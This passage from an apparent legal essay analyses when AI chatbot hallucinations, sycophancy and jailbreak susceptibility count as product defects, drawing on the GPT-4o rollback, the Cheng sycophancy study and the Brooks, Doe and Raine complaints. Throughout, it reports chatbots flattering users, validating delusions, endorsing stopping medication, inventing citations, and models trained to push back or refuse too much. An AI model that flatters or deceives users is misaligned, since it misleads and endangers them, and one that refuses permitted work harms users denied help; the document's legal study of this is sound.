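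Thomson Reuters could answer that lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Austin Litle and colleagues would reduce the damages if a lawyer failed to check, but they wouldn't excuse the vendor. They add a claim under sales law, where a specific statement about a product can become a binding promise that the small print can't cancel. This seems their most practical argument, because a buyer can recover purely financial losses when a seller breaks such a promise.

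They also need to establish that information can be a product. For this they rely on cases in which courts held that Jeppesen's mass-produced aviation charts were products. But in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product, after two people who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the charts as technical tools, comparable to a compass. A week-by-week schedule for coming off a drug seems closer to a chart than to a book about epilepsy, since the user is meant to follow it step by step.

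### Training a model to abstain

Under the alternative-design test, a claimant could propose a model that declines to answer more often. OpenAI's table gives a rough idea of the gain. For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right ones. Abstaining that often is worthwhile unless a right answer does about 25 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. It would also have avoided 65 per cent of o4-mini's wrong answers (49 of 75), which is more than the half a claimant needs to prove causation.

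The two models differ in other ways, so a court should want a retraining experiment that changes only the reward for abstaining. A chatbot that declined half of all questions would be tiresome, and some users would switch to a rival that guesses. The prospect of losing them is one reason companies don't change the reward on their own, but it shouldn't count for much when a jury weighs what users need.

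Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it has to be. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. A model whose chance of being right is p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. At 80 per cent confidence, answering would score −1 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

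The right threshold depends on the harm. If a wrong answer does harm L and a right one has value v, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above L/(L + v). In the invented example about medication questions, a seriously harmful answer cost 50,000 dollars and an answer was worth 100 dollars, so the model should be 99.8 per cent sure that its answer won't do that kind of harm. For a quiz question, where both figures are trivial, 50 per cent may be enough. Kalai and colleagues think that matching penalties to real harms is impractical for general tests, because the harms vary so much between uses. That is a fair point about leaderboards, but a company that sells a dosing tool knows what its customers will ask, so it has little excuse for not matching penalties to harms.

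### Checking sources

A model can also search for documents before it answers and cite them. Searching helps with facts like birthdays, and OpenAI notes that some models get nearly everything right on simple tests such as SimpleQA. But a search may find nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when that happens. The model may also misread what it finds. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study in which AI Overviews regularly gave wrong information and made claims that the cited sources did not support.

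Legal research tools were an early test of the method. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched legal databases before answering still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of test questions. GPT-4 hallucinated more often without such a database. One of the more cautious tools gave incomplete answers to over 60 per cent of the questions, so a lawyer using it would have had to do much of the research by hand. The products have since changed, but a claimant would still have to measure both hallucinations and incomplete answers.

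Checking a quotation is much easier than checking a claim. Ordinary software can search a database for the exact words and remove the quotation if they aren't there. It can also confirm that a cited case exists or that a web address works. These checks are easy to run and remove very little that is true, but they can't establish that a real case supports the sentence that cites it.

### Blocking known falsehoods

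Once someone tells a company that its model makes a particular false claim, the company can add a filter to block it. This works well for a single claim about one person, but it doesn't stop the model from making up others. A broad filter also blocks true statements. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer was about to include certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim. As a result, ChatGPT also couldn't name other people who shared a blocked name.

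Blocking creates a clear record for a court. Once a company has received a complaint with a transcript, it can no longer argue that the falsehood was one unforeseeable output among billions.

### Volokh's negligent-design argument

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, has argued since 2023 that people defamed by a model should sometimes be able to sue its developer for negligent design. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he expects the strongest claims to be about invented quotations, and about fake quotations that a model keeps producing after someone has alerted the company. In both cases the claimant can name a specific precaution that the company failed to take. Walters could not do this in his suit against OpenAI, and argued in effect that a developer is careless if its model hallucinates at all.

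Volokh takes several objections to such lawsuits seriously. Lay jurors may wrongly conclude that a better design was feasible. A company has to pay for its defence even when it wins, which OpenAI can afford but a start-up may not be able to. Developers might also make their models say less about real people to avoid being sued, so that users lose accurate information as well. He replies that people have raised these objections for many other industries, and the law generally lets injured people sue anyway. For example, driverless cars are not exempt from design claims to encourage innovation.

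He calls the overall question hard, and he accepts that the comparison with cars is imperfect because a crash does more serious harm than a false statement about someone. A newspaper can also take extra care over one risky story, while an AI company may not be able to do that for each answer. This second difference matters less for the claims he considers strongest, because software can check every quotation before a user sees it, which no newspaper editor has time to do.

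Congress could settle the matter by giving AI companies immunity, as it did for websites that host other people's posts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against technology-specific statutes in general. He would let judges apply ordinary tort law case by case, partly because large companies tend to shape special rules in their own favour.

### A tool that fabricates nothing

Austin Litle and colleagues go further than Volokh. They propose that a legal research tool has a design defect if its vendor built it on a model that generates text partly at random, even though a feasible alternative with "zero fabrication" existed. The choice of technology would be the defect, however rarely the tool made things up.

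One way to build such an alternative is to show users only passages copied from real documents. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) discusses this "quotes only" design among several ways to reduce false statements. The design can't invent a quotation, but it can still mislead by choosing a case that a later court overruled or by leaving out the sentence that limits a ruling.

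Whether a quotes-only tool does the same job depends on the task. For a lawyer who wants every appeal court decision on a certain clause, a tool that lists and quotes them may be just as good. But a lawyer may also want to know how forty decisions fit together, or how they apply to a client with unusual facts, and want a first draft of the argument quickly. A quotes-only tool leaves that work to the lawyer. Vendors would reasonably call it a search engine and say that customers already had one. Under section 2(b), a claimant would then be comparing two different products, the same difficulty that arises when a claimant proposes a companion app that doesn't act like a companion.

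A better alternative for a claimant to propose is the same generative tool with an automatic check on quotations and citations. The tool would still summarise and draft, so the vendor couldn't call it a different product, and the check would have caught the quotations that CoCounsel allegedly invented. The check would not reliably have caught the misrepresented holdings, since those are errors about what a real case means. The proposal by Austin Litle and colleagues therefore seems right about invented quotations but too broad as a rule about all generative research tools.

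### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her that the release she had signed ruled this out. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports Nippon's allegation that she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered that he had. She dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, at least one of which contained an invented citation.

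Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026 for $10.3 million, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), and argued that Dela Torre was entitled to use it and was responsible for her own arguments. Nippon replied that traditional product liability doctrine makes a company responsible for its tool, although it had not brought a product liability claim. The case was still pending in October.

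The invented citation probably caused little of the harm, because a hopeless motion costs the other side just as much to answer when every case in it is real. *Designed to Cross*, published by Stanford Law School, therefore argues that the fault lay in ChatGPT answering at all. It says ChatGPT should give general legal information but refuse to draw conclusions about a particular user's case, and that this refusal should be built into the system so that no user can persuade it otherwise. OpenAI reportedly changed its terms to forbid users from relying on ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The Stanford article considers this change only a disclaimer and dates it to October 2024. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* dates it to 29 October 2025, well after Dela Torre had turned to ChatGPT.

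Built-in refusal would disadvantage people without lawyers. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people representing themselves, and some of those people surely have good cases. Refusal would also have prevented the most useful answer ChatGPT could have given Dela Torre, that her lawyer was right, because that is a conclusion about one user's case. That answer might have spared Nippon the whole dispute. If Nippon's account is accurate, the main fault was therefore ChatGPT's false answer, and a model that read the release correctly would have been better than one that refused to read it.

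The parents of the woman with epilepsy also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising without a licence, in their case medicine, according to Law360. The case against answering at all is stronger for the tapering schedule than for Dela Torre's release, which her lawyer had explained in the letters she uploaded. A safe schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug depends on things a patient often can't supply, such as how her doctor would judge her risk of seizures. When the conversation doesn't contain enough to support any specific answer, a confident one is a guess even if it happens to be right, and a safer design would say what is missing.

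### Which hallucinations would be defects

Most hallucinations, such as a wrong birthday in a school essay, may be a nuisance but don't endanger anybody, so they would not be defects under any of these standards.

Under the expectation test, the setting matters most. A tool sold for legal research falls well below what its users expect when it invents a case, but because their loss is financial, they may have to sue over a broken promise rather than a defect. A false statement from a general chatbot is harder to call a defect if the user had good reason to doubt it, as Riehl did. The claim is stronger if the chatbot plainly and confidently tells a patient that a dangerous step is safe, because a general warning about mistakes does little to prepare anyone for that.

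The alternative-design test would count a different set of false statements as defects. It would cover invented quotations that a simple check would have removed, falsehoods that a company left in place after a specific complaint, and guesses that a model would have withheld after better training, provided that users didn't lose too many good answers as a result. It would not count a false statement that had strong support, such as an error repeated in every reliable source, even in an expensive tool whose buyers expected perfection.

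Few hallucinations are malfunctions. The most likely candidate is a made-up accusation of a crime, because a person who invented one and passed it on could be liable for defamation. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, such an output could be enough to take a negligence claim to a jury, but the claimant would still need an injury, which Walters admitted he didn't have.

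## Flattery and agreement: when sycophancy is a defect

A sycophantic answer can mislead someone without containing a clear factual error. One person asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o took the user's side and called their "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable. Searching for sources or checking quotations can reduce hallucination, but it would not have improved that answer much.

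Sycophancy is riskier when users ask about medicines. Someone who is sick of an epilepsy drug's side effects may ask about it in a way that shows they hope to stop taking it, which makes a sycophantic model more likely to write them a tapering schedule.

### How approval becomes agreement

People tend to like answers that agree with them. If raters often prefer agreement, the reward model gives it a higher score, and further training makes the chatbot agree more. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research Anthropic published in 2023, in which models trained on human preferences sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

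Developers usually combine several reward signals, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets. In an invented example, the total reward is

quality score + w × approval score,

where w is the weight on users' approval. An answer that corrects the user scores 2 for quality and 0 for approval, and an answer that agrees scores 1 for quality and 3 for approval. If w is zero, the correction wins by 2 to 1. If w is 0.5, the agreeable answer wins by 2.5 to 2. The result flips when w passes one third, although nobody set out to reward flattery.

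This gives a claimant a fairly clear design choice to challenge. The statistics of pretraining imply a minimum rate of errors such as false birthdays, but no such minimum is known for flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

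OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided not to hold the update back because of their impressions alone, and released it because users had liked it.

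The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's brief describes some of what users then reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medications and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it said that launching had been "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future releases, even when user tests looked good.

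This account would greatly help a claimant in a negligence case. OpenAI could reasonably say that a vague feeling among some testers was a weak reason to withhold an update that had done well in its tests. It would find it harder to excuse releasing the update without testing for sycophancy, because its Model Spec already prohibited it.

### The rollback as evidence of a safer design

For anyone harmed during those few days, the previous version of GPT-4o is very good evidence of an alternative design. The public was using it on 23 April, and OpenAI needed only about a day to bring it back. Rule 407 might keep evidence of the rollback from a federal jury, but not evidence that the earlier version already existed.

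It is less clear how much safer the earlier version was. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its account gives no score for either version. The evidence is the company's own description of the earlier version as "more balanced" and the complaints about the new one.

The earlier version may also have been worse in other ways. It lacked the update's fresher data and memory improvements, and the users who tried the update liked it. A court should be careful about counting their approval as a benefit, because the new reward signal had trained the model to give responses that users approved of. OpenAI gave up all the improvements to get rid of the flattery, so it presumably did not think they were worth keeping if the flattery stayed too.

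A claimant would do better to propose the same update without the thumbs-up signal. That version might have kept the other improvements, but someone would have to train and test it to know whether it avoids the sycophancy, because OpenAI suspects that several changes caused the problem together. Another alternative is the system prompt that OpenAI wrote on Sunday night. It took very little effort, but OpenAI evidently did not consider it enough, since it started the full rollback the next day.

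### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon measured how often models side with their users and what effect this has. They put more than 11,000 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o, and had another model judge whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

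When the models clearly took a side on statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, they endorsed the statement 47 per cent of the time on average. The typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI-written reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had reported two of these experiments in an October 2025 preprint, and the published version added the one that varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. The table gives the average effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

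| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

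These are large effects for one short exchange, but the comparison probably overstates sycophancy's influence. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they measure the gap between an adviser who approves and one who disapproves. Disapproval was the majority view in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was right in the live chats, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The disputes were also fairly minor, and participants reported what they intended to do, not what they did. The experiments therefore can't show how often sycophancy leads to a breakdown or a death.

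### What users like and what they expect

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the AI more after reading them, and were more willing to use it again. This is a problem for the expectation test, because OpenAI could argue that a model can hardly fall short of users' expectations if they prefer it to the alternative.

But people can like a product because they are mistaken about it. Someone whose bathroom scales read three kilos too low may be delighted with them and still expect them to be accurate. Similarly, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They apparently expected an honest opinion and believed they had received one.

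The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o are harder to explain this way, because many of them had used the model for months and knew what it was like. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but after the protests it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and that some users seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

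Even so, the protests are weak evidence that users wanted a model to call a bad plan good. Some had built their work around the model, and others missed its tone. People can also want comfort from a chatbot without expecting it to approve of something dangerous.

The test depends on what ordinary consumers expect, not simply on what they enjoy. It is harder to say what they would expect if they thought about it. Geistfeld's standard, what a well-informed consumer would expect, works better for sycophancy than for frank advice about drugs. Well-informed people would still disagree about how kind a chatbot should be about their poetry, but few would choose one that was secretly biased towards answering "yes" when they asked whether it was safe to stop taking a medicine.

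What users reasonably expect therefore depends on what they ask for. Someone who asks for an honest opinion expects one, but a user who wants cheering up after a bad day expects sympathy. A companion app that openly promised to always take the user's side might lower the expectation of honesty, at least under the American test. A European court could still ask whether a person is entitled to something safer.

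Warning users that they are talking to an AI would do little to reduce its influence. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

### Training a model to agree less

Under the alternative-design test, a claimant would have to show that a developer could reduce sycophancy without making the model much less useful. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that, on prompts written to draw out sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent. By the arithmetic of the replay experiment, GPT-5 would have avoided at least 58 per cent of GPT-4o's sycophantic replies, more than the half that a claimant needs.

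GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so this doesn't show what a change to GPT-4o's training alone would have achieved. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. After complaints that GPT-5 seemed cold, OpenAI made the model warmer and said that its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

A 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher came closer to isolating one change by training five models to sound warmer and comparing each with its original. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user seemed sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer that relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

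Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change how much a sycophantic reply affected people's judgement, which suggests that a developer could keep the warmth and remove the unearned approval. That seems encouraging for claimants, but the study of warmer models suggests that training a model to be warm can also make it give unearned approval. A claimant would therefore need an expert to show that the particular model could be both warm and honest.

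Training a model to be less sycophantic can also make it push back too much. In December 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its newer models took over real conversations that had already gone wrong with older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37 per cent of these conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 10 per cent. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had then reduced this tendency in Opus.

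Needless disagreement can be dangerous as well as irritating. If a patient correctly suspects that a pharmacist has given her the wrong dose, a model trained to challenge its users might talk her out of checking. That harm counts against the new design in the cost-benefit formula. The loss of flattery should count for much less. Cheng and colleagues' participants were about 13 per cent more willing to return to a sycophantic adviser, so the developer could lose traffic by removing the flattery, but a jury has little reason to treat that as a loss to users.

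Outsiders have trouble checking the companies' figures. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) criticises OpenAI for publishing occasional snapshots based on measures it chose itself, and for warning that later figures might not be comparable. The paper suggests that companies run and publish experiments comparing short and long memory. Such an experiment would help a claimant, because a company can switch off a memory feature without retraining the model.

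### A test that changes only what the user wants

It is often hard to tell whether a single answer is sycophantic, because the user may be right. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes giving the model the same facts and task several times, changing only the conclusion the user seems to hope for. If the model's conclusion, confidence or cited authorities shift towards the user's hopes, the model is sycophantic.

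The tester then changes a fact that should affect the answer, to check that the answer changes too. A refusal counts as an answer. Disagreeing by default is as much a defect as agreeing by default. The article recommends repeating the test many times and over whole conversations, since a model may pass on one question but drift as the conversation continues.

In an invented example, a woman describes her epilepsy and her medicine and asks whether she can safely stop taking it. On the facts she gives, she can't. An expert asks four models each version of her question 100 times and counts the answers that say stopping is safe.

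| Version of the question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She shows no preference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| She hopes to stop | 45 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| She hopes to stay on the drug | 3 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| No preference, but her neurologist has examined her and planned a supervised withdrawal | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Model A is sycophantic. It gives 45 dangerous answers per 100 to users who hope to stop and 10 per 100 to neutral users, so the hope of stopping adds 35 per 100 (95 per cent interval about 24 to 46). If Model A had answered hopeful users as it answered neutral ones, it would have avoided 78 per cent of the dangerous answers it gave them (1 − 10/45).

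Model B contradicts its users, which is dangerous for a woman who would rather stay on her medicine. Model C's answers barely change with her wishes, and chance could easily explain the difference of one or two. They do change with the neurologist's plan, as they should. Model D tells everyone to ask a doctor, so its advice never depends on her wishes, but it also ignores that she has already asked one.

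The test is good evidence because it doesn't require agreement on the ideal answer, and an expert can run it through the ordinary chat window. But it only measures whether a model's answers are independent of the user's wishes, so Model C passes even though it gives a dangerous answer to one neutral question in ten. A user's wishes should sometimes also affect how a model helps. A woman who is desperate to stop may do so whatever the model says, so a good model might warn her more firmly about seizures while giving the same answer about safety.

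The test result also doesn't identify a better design. For legal questions, the Stanford article suggests a gentler version of the built-in refusal that "Designed to Cross" called for. Before recommending a course of action or writing a document for the user to file, the model would ask for missing facts and set out the opposing arguments. It would stop and refer the user to a lawyer only when the risk was higher, for example if the user mentioned a deadline or a criminal charge. For medicines, a model with a similar design could ask who had prescribed the drug before saying anything about stopping it. Most questions would be unaffected, so this should cause much less over-refusal than a ban on the subject.

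### The Shamblin and Brooks complaints

Plaintiffs in two of the lawsuits in the San Francisco proceeding blame sycophancy, among other features of ChatGPT. Both suits are listed in the February order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI has not been found liable in either. When these and several other suits were filed in November 2025, the company called the situation heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world support.

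The parents of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says that OpenAI designed the model to keep track of past conversations, mirror users' emotions, respond with affection and ask follow-up questions that kept users talking. On this theory, the model's agreement did harm because it came from something that seemed to know him. The parents would probably have to show that a version without some of these features would have responded differently over a long period, which is much harder than showing that it would have answered one question differently.

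In Tech Justice Law Project's amended complaint, *Brooks v. OpenAI*, Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, alleges that a question he asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025 grew into weeks of delusion. He says ChatGPT told him he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and encouraged him to alert security agencies. He allegedly spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days. He says he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and ChatGPT reassured him each time, answering "Not even remotely crazy" when he asked whether he sounded delusional.

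Those requests are the strongest part of his case under the expectation test. A jury may not know how a chatbot should behave after 300 hours, but it can judge what someone expects when he asks plainly whether he is deluded. His claim would also fit Masterman and Viscusi's narrower test, since he asked the question to protect himself and the answer made the danger worse.

His evidence of a safer design is more mixed. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by the time he asked about pi. He can't offer the restored model as the safer design, because that model, or a close successor, is the one he says harmed him. The rollback may even count slightly against OpenAI, because it suggests the company knew about the problem and had removed only the worst of it.

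Brooks also points out that when he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that they were real at close to zero. But Gemini was responding to a summary from a man who had begun to have doubts, without weeks of earlier conversation. A fair comparison would give both models the same long transcript, or ask ChatGPT the same question in a new conversation with its memory off.

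The complaint suggests that OpenAI could have used its existing tools to interrupt Brooks, noting that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce song lyrics. But lyrics are far easier to recognise than a delusion about number theory. OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages by type, are a better example. An independent investigator ran a set of them on one long conversation, and they flagged 83 per cent of ChatGPT's messages for "over-validation" of Brooks. The tools evidently could detect the pattern. To judge whether OpenAI should have used them on live conversations, a court would also need to know how often they flag harmless ones, because interrupting every flagged conversation would ruin the product if, say, half of the harmless ones were flagged.

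According to the complaint, an OpenAI support agent wrote that Brooks's experience went beyond typical errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". This may be his most quotable evidence, and a jury might take it as an admission, although a support agent probably hadn't investigated the design.

### The Doe complaint

Jane Doe, the claimant in Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), never used the product herself. She alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to get professional help, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity". She alleges that he then used it to write reports in the style of a psychologist, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent, and that he sent such reports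 to her family and colleagues. He was later arrested on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

Doe argues that OpenAI removed a safeguard it once had. According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the model to reject false premises, while later versions of the Model Spec told it to stay in difficult conversations. An earlier rule helps show that OpenAI had thought of the precaution, but not that older models reliably followed it or that any model could have recognised a false premise in a private quarrel from one side's account.

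She also proposes that ChatGPT should decline to write characterisations of real, named people. This would have prevented the reports about her, but on a broad reading it would also stop a teacher from drafting a reference for a pupil. A narrower rule against clinical or numerical assessments of private individuals would have prevented these reports and affected other users very little. The preference test would also work in her case, because an expert could give a model the same account of a break-up twice, presented once as coming from each partner, and compare the scores.

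Doe may find it difficult to prove any of this because she doesn't have the chat logs and has to rely on the reports and emails he sent. Her negligence claims seem stronger. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and shut it down, and that staff restored it the next day. When she reported him in November, OpenAI's support team called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more. If her allegations are true, the company may have been careless even if GPT-4o was no more sycophantic than it had to be.

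### The attorneys general and consumer protection

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits, safety tests before release, and a system for notifying users exposed to harmful outputs. They also warned that companies might already be breaking state laws. The letter was not binding, and the attorneys general did not define how much agreement is too much. An auditor would need a way to measure that, and the preference test is a reasonable start.

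The attorneys general can also use consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a product. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model towards goals they didn't ask for. The proposal mainly concerns state AI laws and doesn't mention sycophancy, but the Stanford article argues that its reasoning would cover a chatbot trained to keep people talking when they had asked for an honest assessment. The Commission would have to prove that the company had misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company could have built a better model.

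## Safeguards that users get around: when susceptibility to jailbreaks is a defect

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot whether it is safe to stop a medicine, a user who jailbreaks it wants part of it to fail. The harm therefore requires both a user who works against the safeguard and a safeguard that fails. The person harmed may never have used the chatbot or accepted its terms.

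Suppose ChatGPT had refused four times to write the tapering schedule, and the woman with epilepsy had got it on the fifth attempt with a trick from an online forum. OpenAI would say that she had defeated a safeguard meant to protect her. Her parents would reply that thousands of people had read the same forum, so OpenAI should have known about the trick.

### Foreseeable misuse

Makers of physical products have long argued that they should not be held responsible for uses they never intended. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a car's steering column into the driver's head, and General Motors argued that nobody intends a car for collisions. The federal appeals court held that because collisions are a predictable result of driving, a maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause, though it need not build a car in which nobody could get hurt.

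Cigarette lighters are a closer analogy for chatbots, because the danger comes from people the maker does not want as users. In *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003), a two-year-old started a fire with his mother's lighter, which had no child-resistant mechanism. The fire killed him, his mother and another child. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the strict liability claim because the intended users of a lighter are adults, but it let the negligence claim continue. Ohio's Supreme Court had gone further in *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword* (1998), allowing a family to use the risk-utility test against a lighter that its maker intended only for adults.

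Since 1994, American safety rules have required most lighters to have a mechanism that at least 85 per cent of the small children in a test panel cannot operate. A lighter can therefore meet the standard even if some children get past the mechanism. Courts have no comparable figure for judging a chatbot's safeguards.

Defendants will prefer cases about machine guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a 17-year-old operator injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the maker was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the maker could have foreseen it. Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard came off easily. It therefore matters a great deal how easily a user can defeat the safeguard.

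Neither case fits a hosted chatbot exactly, because a jailbreak leaves the product, including its weights and filters, unchanged. The user has found an input that the safeguard, as designed, does not stop, which looks more like an existing gap in the safeguard than a modification by the user.

### The user's own act

In California, misuse of a product defeats a claim completely only if the maker proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee and should count as the sole cause of the harm. AI companies would find this hard to prove about jailbreaks in general, since they pay people to look for them.

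Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a claimant recovers. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after his car's door opened in a collision and he fell out. There was evidence that he had been drinking and had not fastened his seat belt. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could reduce the damages by his share of the fault, even in a strict liability case. A jury could likewise reduce the damages of an adult who spent an evening defeating a chatbot's safeguards. It would probably put much less blame on a suicidal teenager, and an injured bystander is usually not at fault.

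Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeal decision, a suicide normally breaks the causal link between a careless act and the death, unless the act left the person unable to resist the impulse to kill themselves. This rule fits a careless driver whose victim later dies by suicide better than it fits a company whose safeguard was supposed to prevent suicide.

A similar rule applies to crimes against other people. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a criminal's act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that act was likely. For example, a locksmith who fits a useless lock can still be liable for a burglary. The claimant must still show that the chatbot's answer contributed to the crime, which is difficult if the attacker could have found the same information in a library.

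The European Union's Product Liability Directive gives bystanders more protection. Under Article 13, a maker remains fully liable even if a third party helped to cause the damage, though a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The recitals treat misuse as foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and give children's behaviour as an example.

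### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their suit is part of the San Francisco proceeding. They allege that GPT-4o discussed suicide with him for months, helped him plan it and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing interrupted the conversations.

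OpenAI responded in November 2025 that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms forbid people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

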